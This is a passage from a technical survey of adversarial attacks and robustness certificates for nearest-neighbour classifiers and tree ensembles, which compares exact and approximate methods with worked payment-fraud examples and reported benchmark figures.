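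Wang and colleagues say their method was the first to compute the exact radius for 1-NN. Yang and colleagues say that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell introduced the same exact attack as theirs at about the same time. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell project a point onto a Voronoi cell by solving a quadratic program with n − 1 constraints. This is the inner step of the region-based attack, and repeating it for every cell with another label gives the exact attack on 1-NN. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell were mainly interested in neural networks, which they trained on adversarial examples drawn from anywhere in a training point's cell instead of from a ball of fixed size.

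For k-NN, the number of regions grows roughly as n^k, so the attack takes polynomial time only if k is fixed. Yang and colleagues left open whether a faster exact algorithm exists, and Barceló and colleagues have since given a partly negative answer for k-NN. They study counterfactual explanations, which tell a person the smallest change that would have altered a decision. Finding one is mathematically the same problem as finding the closest adversarial example. They show that under ℓ2 this problem is W[1]-hard in k, which means that, under widely believed assumptions, the exponent of n in the running time of every exact algorithm grows with k. If ℓ1 distance determines both the neighbours and the size of the change, the problem is NP-complete, so the failure of convexity under ℓ1 is a real obstacle and not only a gap in the proof.

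A single tree is easy to attack because it has only L regions. For ensembles the problem is NP-hard, so we should expect some exponential growth with the number of trees in the worst case. Real ensembles can be much easier to attack. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, compress a tree ensemble into an equivalent set of labelled boxes, then search for the nearest box with a different label. On several real datasets, they found exact answers within milliseconds per query, orders of magnitude faster than exact methods that start from scratch for each input.

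### Searching only the regions that hold training points

When there are too many regions, Yang and colleagues search only a few of them. Their approximate attack takes the s′ training points closest to x whose training labels differ from f(x). It solves the convex program for the region containing each point and returns the result closest to x. For 3-NN, a training point's region is defined by its three nearest stored points, including itself. For a forest, it is the overlap of the leaves that the point reaches. They used s′ = 50 for 3-NN and s′ = 100 for random forests. The running time falls from s · poly(m, d) to s′ · poly(m, d).

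They claim that the output is always a valid adversarial example, since each region searched contains a training point whose label differs from f(x). This argument has a gap, because a region's label is the classifier's prediction there, and a classifier can mislabel its own training points.

The bank's stored payments, fraudulent at (5, 2) and (9, 2) and legitimate at (2, 2) and (4, 5), show how this can happen. 3-NN labels the new payment at (4, 2) legitimate. The closest stored payment with the other label is at (5, 2), but 3-NN labels that point legitimate too, because its three nearest stored payments are itself and the two legitimate ones. These are also the three nearest to (4, 2), so the attack searches the region that already contains the input and returns the input unchanged, at a distance of 0. Raising s′ to 2 adds the region of (9, 2), which 3-NN does label fraudulent, but the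 attack still returns the input because it keeps the smallest distance.

The claim holds for 1-NN unless identical inputs carry different labels, because every stored point is its own nearest neighbour. It also holds for a single tree grown until each leaf contains one class. But Yang and colleagues used the approximate attack mainly on 3-NN and on forests of trees limited to depth 5, both of which can mislabel training points. Any invalid outputs in their averages would make these classifiers look less robust than they are.

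To fix this, the attacker runs the classifier on each selected training point and discards the regions where the prediction equals f(x). The paper's description of the approximate attack doesn't include this check. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post about the same work, instead describes the approximation as restricting the outer minimum to regions that contain a training point. The outer minimum covers only regions with another predicted label, so this version already includes the check.

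Even with the check, the approximate attack may not return the closest adversarial example. In the payment example with s′ = 2, it would now return (5.5, 2), at a distance of 1.5, where (9, 2) replaces (2, 2) among the three nearest stored payments. But there is a closer adversarial example at about (5.18, 1.29), only 1.37 from the input, where (9, 2) replaces (4, 5) instead. The three nearest payments are then (5, 2), (9, 2) and (2, 2). None of the four stored payments lies in the region where these three are nearest, so the approximate attack cannot find this example however large s′ is.

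With 1-NN, every cell contains its own stored point, so the attack can miss the best cell only by stopping too early. Suppose the payment amount is the only feature, with legitimate payments stored at 4 and 6 and fraudulent ones at 0 and 7. For an input at 4, the closest fraudulent payment is the one at 7, whose cell begins at 6.5, which is 2.5 from the input. The fraudulent payment at 0 is farther away, but its cell ends at 2, which is only 2 from the input. With s′ = 1, the attack returns the cell around 7, although the cell around 0 is closer.

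In practice, this second kind of error is small. Wang and colleagues (2019) compared partial searches with the exact answer for 1-NN on 100 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Searching only the cell of the nearest stored image with another label gave an average ℓ2 distance of 1.530 on MNIST, against an exact value of 1.491, and 1.142 on Fashion-MNIST, against 1.128. Searching the nearest 10 cells gave the exact average to three decimal places on both. Yang and colleagues found that the approximate and exact attacks on 1-NN differed by at most 0.003 on average on each of their nine datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

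We can infer little from these results about 3-NN or forests, where the closest adversarial example can lie in a region without training points. For these classifiers, the approximate attack gives only an upper bound on the radius, which can be loose for forests. On one dataset, a black-box attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.364, compared with 0.446 for the approximate region-based attack.

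*Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) also limits its search, deliberately, to "live" regions, those that contain at least one data point. This makes the search fast enough for interactive use in some cases and keeps the suggested changes in parts of the input space where real data occur. The restriction helps when the aim is to give a person realistic advice, but it is a weakness when measuring robustness, because an attacker has no reason to avoid regions without training data.

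## Finding and ruling out adversarial examples for nearest neighbours

The exact region-based attack scales poorly beyond k = 1, because many sets of neighbours can flip the vote. Suppose a classifier stores 1,000 points of each of two labels. With k = 1, the attacker has 1,000 cells to search. With k = 3, any set of three neighbours with at least two of the other label flips the vote, and there are about 666 million such sets. With k = 5, there are about 133 trillion. Many of these sets have empty cells, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones, so practical attacks for k > 1 search only part of the space.

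### Moving in a straight line

The direct attack moves the input in a straight line towards stored points with another label. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, describe a version for any k:

1. Find the closest stored point with another label.
2. Add more points with that same label, each time taking the one closest to the mean of those chosen so far, until there are k/2 of them, rounded up.
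3. Move the input towards the mean of the chosen points, and use binary search to find where the label changes.

The bank's stored payments are again fraudulent at (5, 2) and (9, 2) and legitimate at (2, 2) and (4, 5). 3-NN labels the payment at (4, 2) legitimate. The attack chooses the two fraudulent payments and moves the payment towards their mean, (7, 2), which raises the amount and leaves the frequency unchanged. The label flips just past (5.5, 2), at a distance of 1.5. The closest adversarial example is only 1.37 away, but the attack misses it because reaching it also requires lowering the frequency.

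For k = 1, the attack tries every stored point with another label and keeps the best result. Wang and colleagues (2019) refuted Sitawarin and Wagner's belief that this was optimal. For larger k, the attack can also fail to find an adversarial example, because k-NN may not give the mean of several points their label. On MNIST, the attack lowered the accuracy of k-NN only from 95.74% to 78.34%.

A cruder version moves the input towards the mean of an entire class. It lowered accuracy to 5.89%, but the average ℓ2 change was 8.61, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Sitawarin and Wagner note that the altered digits also look more like the target class to people. Both versions used only five steps of binary search, which can overshoot the boundary by up to 1/32 of the length of the line searched.

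### Gradient descent on a softened vote

In k-NN, a stored point votes if its distance from the input is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 gradient attack replaces this hard cut-off with a sigmoid σ, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The attack picks m nearby stored points of one other label, called guide samples, and looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

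Σ σ(‖xᵢ − x′‖ − η),

where the sum runs over the guide samples xᵢ. A guide sample well inside the cut-off adds almost nothing to the sum, and one far outside adds almost 1. The gradient is steepest near the cut-off, so the attack concentrates on the points that are closest to gaining a vote. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 9.89% with an average change of 6.57, smaller than either straight-line attack needed.

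This version chooses η and the guide samples once, and both become outdated as the input moves. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, update them every 20 steps. They also take half of the guide samples from the input's own label, so that the attack can push those points out of the vote, and they replace the sigmoid with a hinge:

Σ max{wᵢ(‖xᵢ − x′‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖x′ − x‖².

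Here wᵢ is +1 for guide samples with the other label and −1 for those with the input's label. The small constant Δ prevents ties, and c sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. The attack repeats the descent for several values of c and from several starting points, including nearby stored points with another label. It keeps the smallest change that flips the label.

For the payment at (4, 2) and k = 3, the third-nearest payment is 3 away, so η = 3. The fraudulent payment at (5, 2) already has a vote and adds nothing to the sum. The one at (9, 2) pulls the input to the right, while one legitimate payment pushes it to the right and the other pushes it down. These three contributions add up to a first step in the direction (14, −6), so the attack raises the amount and lowers the frequency. The shortest route to an adversarial example is in the direction (10, −6).

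Sitawarin and Wagner compared the attacks on telling the digit 3 from the digit 5, with 1,000 stored images of each. The running times are totals for 100 test images:

| k | Attack | Average ℓ2 change | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, approximate | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.434 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
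| 3 | Region-based, approximate | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.913 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, approximate | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.976 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Gradient, 2020 | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

At k = 1, where the size of the smallest adversarial change is known exactly, the 2020 attack overestimates it by 11%. At k = 3 and k = 5, the attack finds changes that are 0.6% and 5% smaller, respectively, than those found by the approximate region-based attack, and it is more than 100 times faster.

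The strength of the attack can decide which model looks more robust. In a test on the full MNIST training set, the 2019 attack needed an average change of 3.32 to fool 5-NN and failed on 3% of images. Fooling an adversarially trained neural network took an average change of 2.83, so 5-NN appeared more robust. The 2020 attack reversed the order by fooling 5-NN on every image with an average change of 2.19, which is still only an upper bound on the average minimum change needed.

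In *AdvKnn*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attack k-NN using gradients from a neural-network block that approximates its output. They report higher success rates and smaller changes to the input than earlier attacks, but Sitawarin and Wagner did not include this attack in their 2020 comparison.

### Searching outwards from the input

GeoAdEx, an attack by Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, starts from the input's own cell and works outwards, so it can also reach cells that contain no training points. A higher-order Voronoi diagram has one cell for each set of k nearest neighbours, and the flat pieces of boundary between cells are called facets. The attack proceeds as follows:

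1. Find the cell that contains the input, and compute the distance from the input to each of its facets.
2. Put the facets in a queue, closest first.
3. Take the closest facet from the queue. If the cell behind it has a different label, stop and return the distance to that facet.
4. Otherwise, add the facets of the new cell to the queue and return to step 3.

In the payment example, the input's cell has two facets. The payment (9, 2) replaces (4, 5) among the three nearest payments across the first facet, at a distance of 1.37, and replaces (2, 2) across the second, at 1.5. GeoAdEx crosses the closer facet, finds that the new cell has the label "fraudulent", and returns the exact radius of 1.37, which the approximate region-based attack misses.

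With unlimited time, this search is exact. If there is an adversarial example at distance u, the straight line from the input to that example passes through a chain of cells, and every facet the line crosses is at most u from the input. The search therefore reaches the end of the chain before it takes any facet farther away than u. For the same reason, if the search stops early, the distance to the last facet it took from the queue is a lower bound on the radius. Wang and colleagues (2019) had already given both upper and lower bounds for k-NN, although Sitawarin and colleagues said two years later that no earlier method had.

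Finding the facets is the slowest step. Crossing a facet replaces one of the cell's k stored points with another, so a cell has up to k(n − k) candidate facets, or 5,991 with n = 2,000 and k = 3. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the new point must be a neighbour, in the ordinary 1-NN diagram, of at least one of the k points in the current set. Computing those neighbours is also slow when there are many features, so for k > 1 they consider only the stored points closest to each of the k points. This can miss facets, and GeoAdEx then loses its guarantee of exactness and its lower bound. Its output is still a valid upper bound, because it checks the distance to the final cell against all stored points.

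They tested this approximate version on seven datasets, with 100 test points in each of ten runs. The table gives the average ℓ2 change at k = 3. The attack by Wang and colleagues picks a promising set of neighbours and solves the convex program for that set.

| Dataset | Region-based, approximate | Wang and colleagues | Gradient, 2020 | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.466 | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.365 |
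| Covtype | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.145 |
| Diabetes | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Fourclass | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Gaussian | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Letters | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

GeoAdEx has the lowest average on every dataset, but on the last four its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the gradient attack. Its average advantage over the best competitor falls from 11% at k = 3 to 8% at k = 5 and 4% at k = 7. At k = 7 the gradient attack does slightly better on three datasets. GeoAdEx starts from a result of that attack and can only improve on it, so the two sets of results presumably came from different runs or settings.

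The advantage is largest where the classes overlap, because more small cells with another label then lie close to the input. GeoAdEx is also slow, sometimes taking ten times as long as the second-best attack. With about one second per input on the Australian and Diabetes datasets, at least one competitor was faster and found smaller changes. With more time, GeoAdEx found changes 10% to 20% smaller than the second-best attack on the three datasets tested, while the other attacks gained little from it.

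### Skipping most of the cells

Wang and colleagues made the exact attack on 1-NN practical by proving that most cells are too far away to contain the closest adversarial example. For each stored point xⱼ with another label, they look for the smallest change that brings the input x at least as close to xⱼ as to every stored point xᵢ with the predicted label. They can ignore other points without the predicted label, because the prediction still changes if one of them is closer than xⱼ.

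To get closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ, the input has to cross the bisector between them, which is at a distance of

Cᵢⱼ = max(‖x − xⱼ‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖², 0) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

The input has to cross all of these bisectors, so the largest Cᵢⱼ over i is a lower bound on the change needed for xⱼ. The smallest of these bounds over all j is a lower bound on the robustness radius.

This is a special case of duality. Every convex quadratic program (the primal problem) has a dual, a maximisation problem with one non-negative variable per constraint. Any choice of these variables gives a lower bound on the primal minimum, and here the best choice gives the minimum itself. Setting all but one variable to zero gives the bound Cᵢⱼ. Using several non-zero variables can give a tighter bound. For example, with label 0 stored at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and label 1 at (4, 2), the input (1, −1.5) is 2.01 from one bisector and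 2 from the other. The larger distance, 2.01, is a valid lower bound, but the exact radius is 2.06 because the input has to cross both bisectors.

The exact algorithm first sorts the stored points with other labels by their distance from the input. It solves the program for the closest one, which gives an upper bound on the radius. Before solving each later program, it computes a few of the lower bounds Cᵢⱼ and skips the program if any of them exceeds the smallest upper bound so far. Suppose amount is the only feature, with legitimate payments stored at 4 and 6 and fraudulent ones at 0, 7 and 20. For an input at 4, the program for 7 gives 2.5. The lower bound for 0 is 2, which is less than 2.5, so the algorithm solves that program too and gets 2. The lower bound for 20 is at least 8, so it skips that program.

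On MNIST, this reduced the number of programs per test image from about 54,000 to 2.53 on average. Without the sorting, the average was 25.49. The remaining programs are also easy to solve, because few bisectors touch the solution and so most dual variables are zero. In a sample of 100 programs, an average of about 50 out of roughly 7,600 were non-zero. Wang and colleagues therefore start with every variable at zero and repeatedly update the one that looks most promising. This method was more than 60 times faster than standard solvers in their tests. The whole search took 8.3 seconds per image when run on one image at a time.

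The following results are for 1-NN on 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, with total running times:

| Method | MNIST: average ℓ2 distance | MNIST: time | Fashion-MNIST: average ℓ2 distance | Fashion-MNIST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single bisectors | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| Smooth substitute | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
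| Direct attack, best of 10 targets | 1.755 | 512 s | 1.413 | 504 s |
| Direct attack, one target | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |
| Towards the class mean | 4.561 | 41 s | 4.179 | 39 s |

The exact method is thus about as fast as the heuristics it replaces. Wang and colleagues found that ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 raise the error of 1-NN from 3.41% to exactly 27.06% on MNIST, and from 23.47% to 78.25% on Fashion-MNIST. A convolutional network had lower error without an attack (1.07% and 9.36%), but its error under attack was about 82% on both datasets. Wang and colleagues caution that 1-NN is too inaccurate on more complex images for this comparison to apply there.

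### Lower bounds for larger k

The bisector distances also give a lower bound for larger k. With two labels and k = 3, an attacker needs two stored points of the other label among the three nearest, so one point with the original label may remain. For each xⱼ, the attacker can therefore leave one bisector uncrossed, and the bound uses the second-largest Cᵢⱼ instead of the largest. Since the attacker needs two such points xⱼ, the final bound is the second-smallest of these values. For any odd k, the bound takes the (k + 1)/2-th largest Cᵢⱼ for each xⱼ, and then the (k + 1)/2-th smallest of those values. The computation time does not grow with k.

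For the payment at (4, 2), the fraudulent payment at (5, 2) is already closer than both legitimate ones, so its value is 0. The fraudulent payment at (9, 2) has bisectors at distances of 1.5 and 1.37, so its value is the second-largest, 1.37. The bound is the second-smallest of the two payments' values, which is also 1.37. This equals the exact radius, so the bound proves that the adversarial example GeoAdEx finds is the closest one.

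On real data the bound is looser. Wang and colleagues measured both bounds for telling the digit 8 from the digit 0:

| k | Lower bound | Upper bound, convex programs | Upper bound, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 |

At k = 9 the upper bound is 73% above the lower one, although they call these bounds tight. The upper bounds rise with k while the lower bounds fall slightly, so we can't tell from these figures whether a larger k made the classifier more robust. Wang and colleagues (2018) show theoretically that with a fixed k, the classifier has no robustness in the limit of unlimited data wherever labels are uncertain. This result doesn't hold if k grows fast enough with the data.

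### Certificates from two distances

A simpler certificate for 1-NN needs only the distance to the nearest stored point with the predicted label (the hit) and to the nearest one with any other label (the miss). If the input moves by ‖δ‖, the triangle inequality implies that each distance changes by at most ‖δ‖. The hit can move away by that much while the miss gets closer by the same amount, so the prediction cannot change as long as

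2‖δ‖ < d_miss − d_hit.

1-NN labels the payment at (4, 2) fraudulent, with a hit at distance 1 and a miss at distance 2. The certificate covers any change below 0.5, which is the exact radius here because the two stored payments lie on opposite sides of the input. In other cases the certificate is too cautious. For example, with the three stored points from the duality example and an input at (1, 0), it certifies a radius of 1.30, while the exact radius is 2. Under ℓ2, the certified radius is never larger than the single-bisector bound. But the certificate takes less computation, because it needs no distances between stored points, and it works with any norm.

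For larger k, the set of neighbours stays the same while 2‖δ‖ is below the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th smallest distances. But if those two points are equally far away and have the same label, the gap is 0 and this condition cannot rule out any adversarial examples, even though swapping the points would not change the vote. With two labels and odd k, it is better to compare the distances to the (k + 1)/2-th nearest point of each label, because the label whose point is closer wins the vote.

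If the stored points can move as well as the input, both endpoints of every distance can change. Sumiya (2026) proves in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* that the neighbours stay the same in this case as long as every point moves by less than a quarter of the gap. No larger fraction guarantees this in general.

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, extends this kind of reasoning to whole sets of inputs. The verifier passes a set through the classifier, for example by replacing each distance with an interval. If the payment at (4, 2) can move by up to 0.9, its distances to the four stored payments lie between 0.1 and 1.9, 1.1 and 2.9, 2.1 and 3.9, and 4.1 and 5.9. The last interval doesn't overlap with the others, so for k = 3 the payment at (9, 2) never gets a vote and the label is safe. If the intervals overlap, the verifier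 may fail to prove a label safe even though it is, because it treats the distances as independent when a single movement determines all four. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024) apply abstract interpretation to k-NN.

### Learned distances and learned prototypes

The certificate also suggests a defence, which is to train the classifier so that misses are much farther away than hits. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, does this by learning how to measure distance. The method weights and combines features differently in different parts of the input space, and its training objective rewards a large gap between hit and miss relative to their sum. Moving the input now changes the distance measure itself, so the certificate needs an extra constant κ, which limits how fast any distance can change:

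2κ‖δ‖₂ < d_miss − d_hit.

The version for k neighbours uses the same constant, κ, and a large κ can make the certificate useless. With the settings in Touza's experiments, the formula for κ gives at least about 1,200, so certifying a change of only 0.1 would require the two distances to differ by more than 240. A distance measure that is the same everywhere would have a much smaller κ. Touza tested robustness only with random noise, and in those tests a single learned set of feature weights worked better than the varying one.

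A nearest-prototype classifier replaces the training data with a small number of learned points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. This is 1-NN on a much smaller dataset, so all the certificates for 1-NN apply and take little computation. With 100 prototypes, even the exact attack under ℓ2 requires solving at most 99 convex programs, each with at most 99 bisectors. Saralajew and colleagues (2020) and Voráček and Hein (2022) studied prototype classifiers with certificates of this kind.

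Using few prototypes does not by itself make a classifier robust. Suppose the bank replaces its four stored payments with the mean of each class, (3, 3.5) for legitimate and (7, 2) for fraudulent. This classifier still labels all four payments correctly, but the fraudulent one at (5, 2) is now only 0.26 from the boundary, compared with 1.5 under 1-NN on the original data. Prototypes work as a defence only if training places them where they keep the boundary away from the data.

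## Finding and ruling out adversarial examples for tree ensembles

A single decision tree is easier to attack than 1-NN. Each leaf is a box that sets a separate interval for every feature, so the attacker can work out the change to each feature on its own. If a leaf accepts values of feature j between lⱼ and uⱼ, the smallest change that brings the input x into that interval has size

cⱼ = max(lⱼ − xⱼ, xⱼ − uⱼ, 0).

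The distance from x to the box is the norm of (c₁, …, c_d), and the robustness radius is the smallest such distance over all leaves with another label.

In the two-test tree from the earlier examples, one legitimate leaf holds amounts of at most 7, and the other holds larger amounts with a frequency of at most 6. The fraudulent payment at (10, 9) can reach the first leaf if its amount falls by 3, or the second if its frequency falls by 3. Each change affects only one feature, so the radius is 3 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

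Chen and colleagues find all the boxes in one pass down the tree. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test shortens one interval. With n nodes and d features, this takes time proportional to nd, or to n alone if the algorithm updates the distance on the way down.

### Why several trees are harder

Now suppose three trees with one split each take a majority vote. The first votes "fraudulent" if feature 1 is at least 0.5, the second if feature 2 is at least 0.7, and the third if feature 3 is at least 0.6. The input (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) is below all three thresholds, so all three trees vote "legitimate". Flipping their votes requires increasing features 1, 2 and 3 by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

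The attacker needs two votes, and the first and third require the smallest changes to the input. The closest adversarial example is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), at a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.2 in ℓ1 and about 0.14 in ℓ2.

This was easy because each tree tests a different feature. Suppose the third tree instead votes "fraudulent" if feature 1 is at most 0.3. Flipping its vote still requires a change of 0.1, but the attacker cannot flip both the first and third trees, because feature 1 cannot be both at least 0.5 and at most 0.3. The attacker now has to flip the second tree and one of the others, which takes a perturbation of size 0.2 in ℓ∞ and 0.3 in ℓ1. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees that share features, the attacker has to find leaves that are compatible with one another, change the label, and lie close to the input.

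### The exact attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver can then find the minimum. The variables are:

- a binary variable p for each distinct test in the ensemble, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test
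- a variable l between 0 and 1 for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf
- for ℓ∞ only, a variable b for the largest change to any feature.

The leaf-consistency constraints make these variables describe a real path through each tree. In the two-test tree, let p_a stand for "amount at most 7" and p_f for "frequency at most 6". Let l₁ be the leaf for small amounts, l₂ the other legitimate leaf and l₃ the fraud leaf. The constraints are:

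- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1
- p_a = l₁ = 1 − (l₂ + l₃)
- l₂ ≤ p_f ≤ 1 − l₃

The first constraint allows only one leaf. The second makes the outcome of the root's test agree with that leaf. The third is weaker because the tree checks the frequency only for large amounts. Reaching l₂ forces p_f to be 1 and reaching l₃ forces it to be 0, but reaching l₁ leaves it free, so other trees can determine it. Once the solver has fixed the test variables, the constraints force every leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so declaring the leaf variables as integers is unnecessary.

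Tests of the same feature must also be consistent. If another tree tests whether the amount is at most 4.5, any payment that passes this test also passes the test at 7, so the program requires p₄.₅ ≤ p₇. A final constraint ensures that the label changes. If the leaf values sum to less than zero for the original input, this constraint is Σ vᵢlᵢ ≥ 0, where vᵢ is the value of leaf i.

The objective uses the fact that only the interval between thresholds matters. For a payment with an amount of 4 and thresholds at 4.5 and 7, the ℓ1 cost of changing the amount is

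0.5(1 − p₄.₅) + 2.5(1 − p₇).

The required change is 0 if the amount stays below 4.5, 0.5 if it passes the first threshold, and 3 if it passes both. For ℓ2, the program adds up the squared changes. For ℓ∞, it minimises b while requiring each feature's change to be at most b.

In the example with three trees on three features, let pₖ equal 1 if feature k stays below its threshold, and give the leaves the values −1 and +1. After substituting out the leaf variables, the ℓ1 program is to minimise

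0.1(1 − p₁) + 0.2(1 − p₂) + 0.1(1 − p₃)

subject to (1 − 2p₁) + (1 − 2p₂) + (1 − 2p₃) ≥ 0. The solution is p = (0, 1, 0), with a cost of 0.2.

Solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirement, which gives a lower bound. Here the relaxed program flips one vote fully and another by half, giving a bound of 0.15. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves both versions, and drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The relaxed bound on its own is a poor certificate. Chen and colleagues found that on boosted trees for MNIST it averaged 0.003 in ℓ∞, compared with 0.011 for the exact value, and took almost as long to compute.

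The program can also rule out impossible inputs, which several attacks on tabular data can produce. For example, if four yes-or-no features record which of four professions a customer has, exactly one must be "yes". If pᵢ is 1 when feature i is "no" and 0 when it is "yes", the constraint p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 3 enforces this.

### NP-hardness

The program grows linearly with the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that any fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to make them all true at once.

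They represent each true-or-false variable by a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and turn each clause into a tree that tests its three variables. With m clauses, the one leaf reached when the clause is false has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value +1. If all the clauses are true, the trees' outputs add up to m. If even one is false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists exactly when the clauses can all be true at once.

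The proof does not use distance, so even finding an input with a positive sum at any distance is NP-complete. But the proof relies on trees designed to encode a puzzle, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that trees trained on data may be easier to attack.

### What the exact attack found

They tested this on the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, using 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and the random forest had 80 trees of depth up to 22. The other models were two linear classifiers, a neural network, a support vector machine and a classifier that takes the maximum of several linear functions. Both tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, with test errors of 0.25% for the boosted model and 0.20% for the random forest, but they were the easiest to fool under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

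The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the researchers had only heuristic attacks for the neural network and the support vector machine, and such attacks may overestimate the radius. But the linear models and the maximum classifier, which they attacked exactly, were also more robust than the trees.

The solver was still searching after a day on the ensemble that they hardened by adversarial boosting, so they reported the best adversarial examples it had found after an hour. These give only upper bounds on the ensemble's robustness. Its loss of robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is real, because even the upper bounds were below the exact values for the ordinary boosted model. Its apparent gain in ℓ0 is less certain, since a longer search might have found adversarial examples with fewer changed pixels.

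### How solving time grows

Gerlach and colleagues used the same program with the open-source solver SCIP to measure how solving time depends on forest size. They varied tree depth from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. For each forest, they searched for the ℓ∞ budget at which attacks reduce accuracy by a tenth. Solving time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both tree depth and the number of trees.

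Deeper trees were often less robust on the larger datasets, but the number of trees had little effect on robustness once there were enough of them. An analyst might therefore be able to estimate a suitable budget from a smaller forest. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster on the hard datasets, though Gerlach and colleagues say that estimating the budget this way still needs testing.

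In a comparison of eight training methods on six datasets, checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were about ten times faster to check than most forests, and forests trained with GROOT took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. But depth and number of trees were tuned separately for each method, so some of these differences may come from the size of the ensembles rather than the training method.

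### Certificates from overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues made verification much faster by computing only a lower bound on the radius. For a fixed ℓ∞ budget r, they keep only the leaves that the attacker can reach. They then build a graph with one vertex per leaf and an edge between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves of different trees.

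A clique is a set of vertices that all have edges to one another. A clique with one leaf from every tree is a combination of leaves that some permitted input reaches, because if every two boxes overlap, all the boxes share a common point. Intervals on a line have this property, and boxes do too because a box is an interval in each feature. Some shapes lack it. For example, three discs can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. The permitted inputs also form a box under ℓ∞, so the common point can lie within the budget.

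An input with a negative original sum is safe if no such clique has a positive sum. Checking every clique gives an exact answer and takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, but it takes far too long with many trees and features.

A quick alternative is to add up the largest reachable leaf value in each tree. If the total is negative, the input is safe. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because there may be no single input that reaches all of those leaves. Suppose a payment has an amount of 4 and the attacker can change it by up to 1. One tree outputs +0.2 for amounts above 4.5 and −0.2 otherwise. A second outputs +0.1 for amounts of at most 3.5 and −0.3 otherwise. The largest values add up to +0.3, so the quick bound cannot certify the payment. But no amount is both above 4.5 and at most 3.5, and the three combinations that can occur have sums of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, so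 the payment is safe.

Chen and colleagues therefore merge trees in small groups. Within each group they list the compatible combinations of leaves, each of which is again a box with a single value. They can then merge the groups in the same way. The bound tightens at each level and is exact once all the trees have been merged. Stopping earlier still gives a valid certificate, though it may cover a smaller radius than the true one. A ten-step binary search finds the largest budget that the method can certify.

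For a boosted model with 200 trees, robustly trained on MNIST, they proved that 78% of test images were safe against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact program. The method also accepts a box with a different limit for each feature, so the bank could allow changes to a payment's amount but not to the account's age.

### Changing one leaf at a time

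Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, bound the radius from above. Their attack starts from an adversarial example that may be far from the input, and describes it by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves that it reaches. It then does the following:

1. List the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree.
2. Discard those that give the original label.
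3. Move to the tuple whose box is closest to the input, if it is closer than the current one. Otherwise stop.

The attack skips many trees in step 1 because changing a tree's leaf alone cannot bring the current point closer to the input unless the point lies on the edge of that leaf. In a test on MNIST with 400 trees, the attack considered about 368 neighbouring tuples per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

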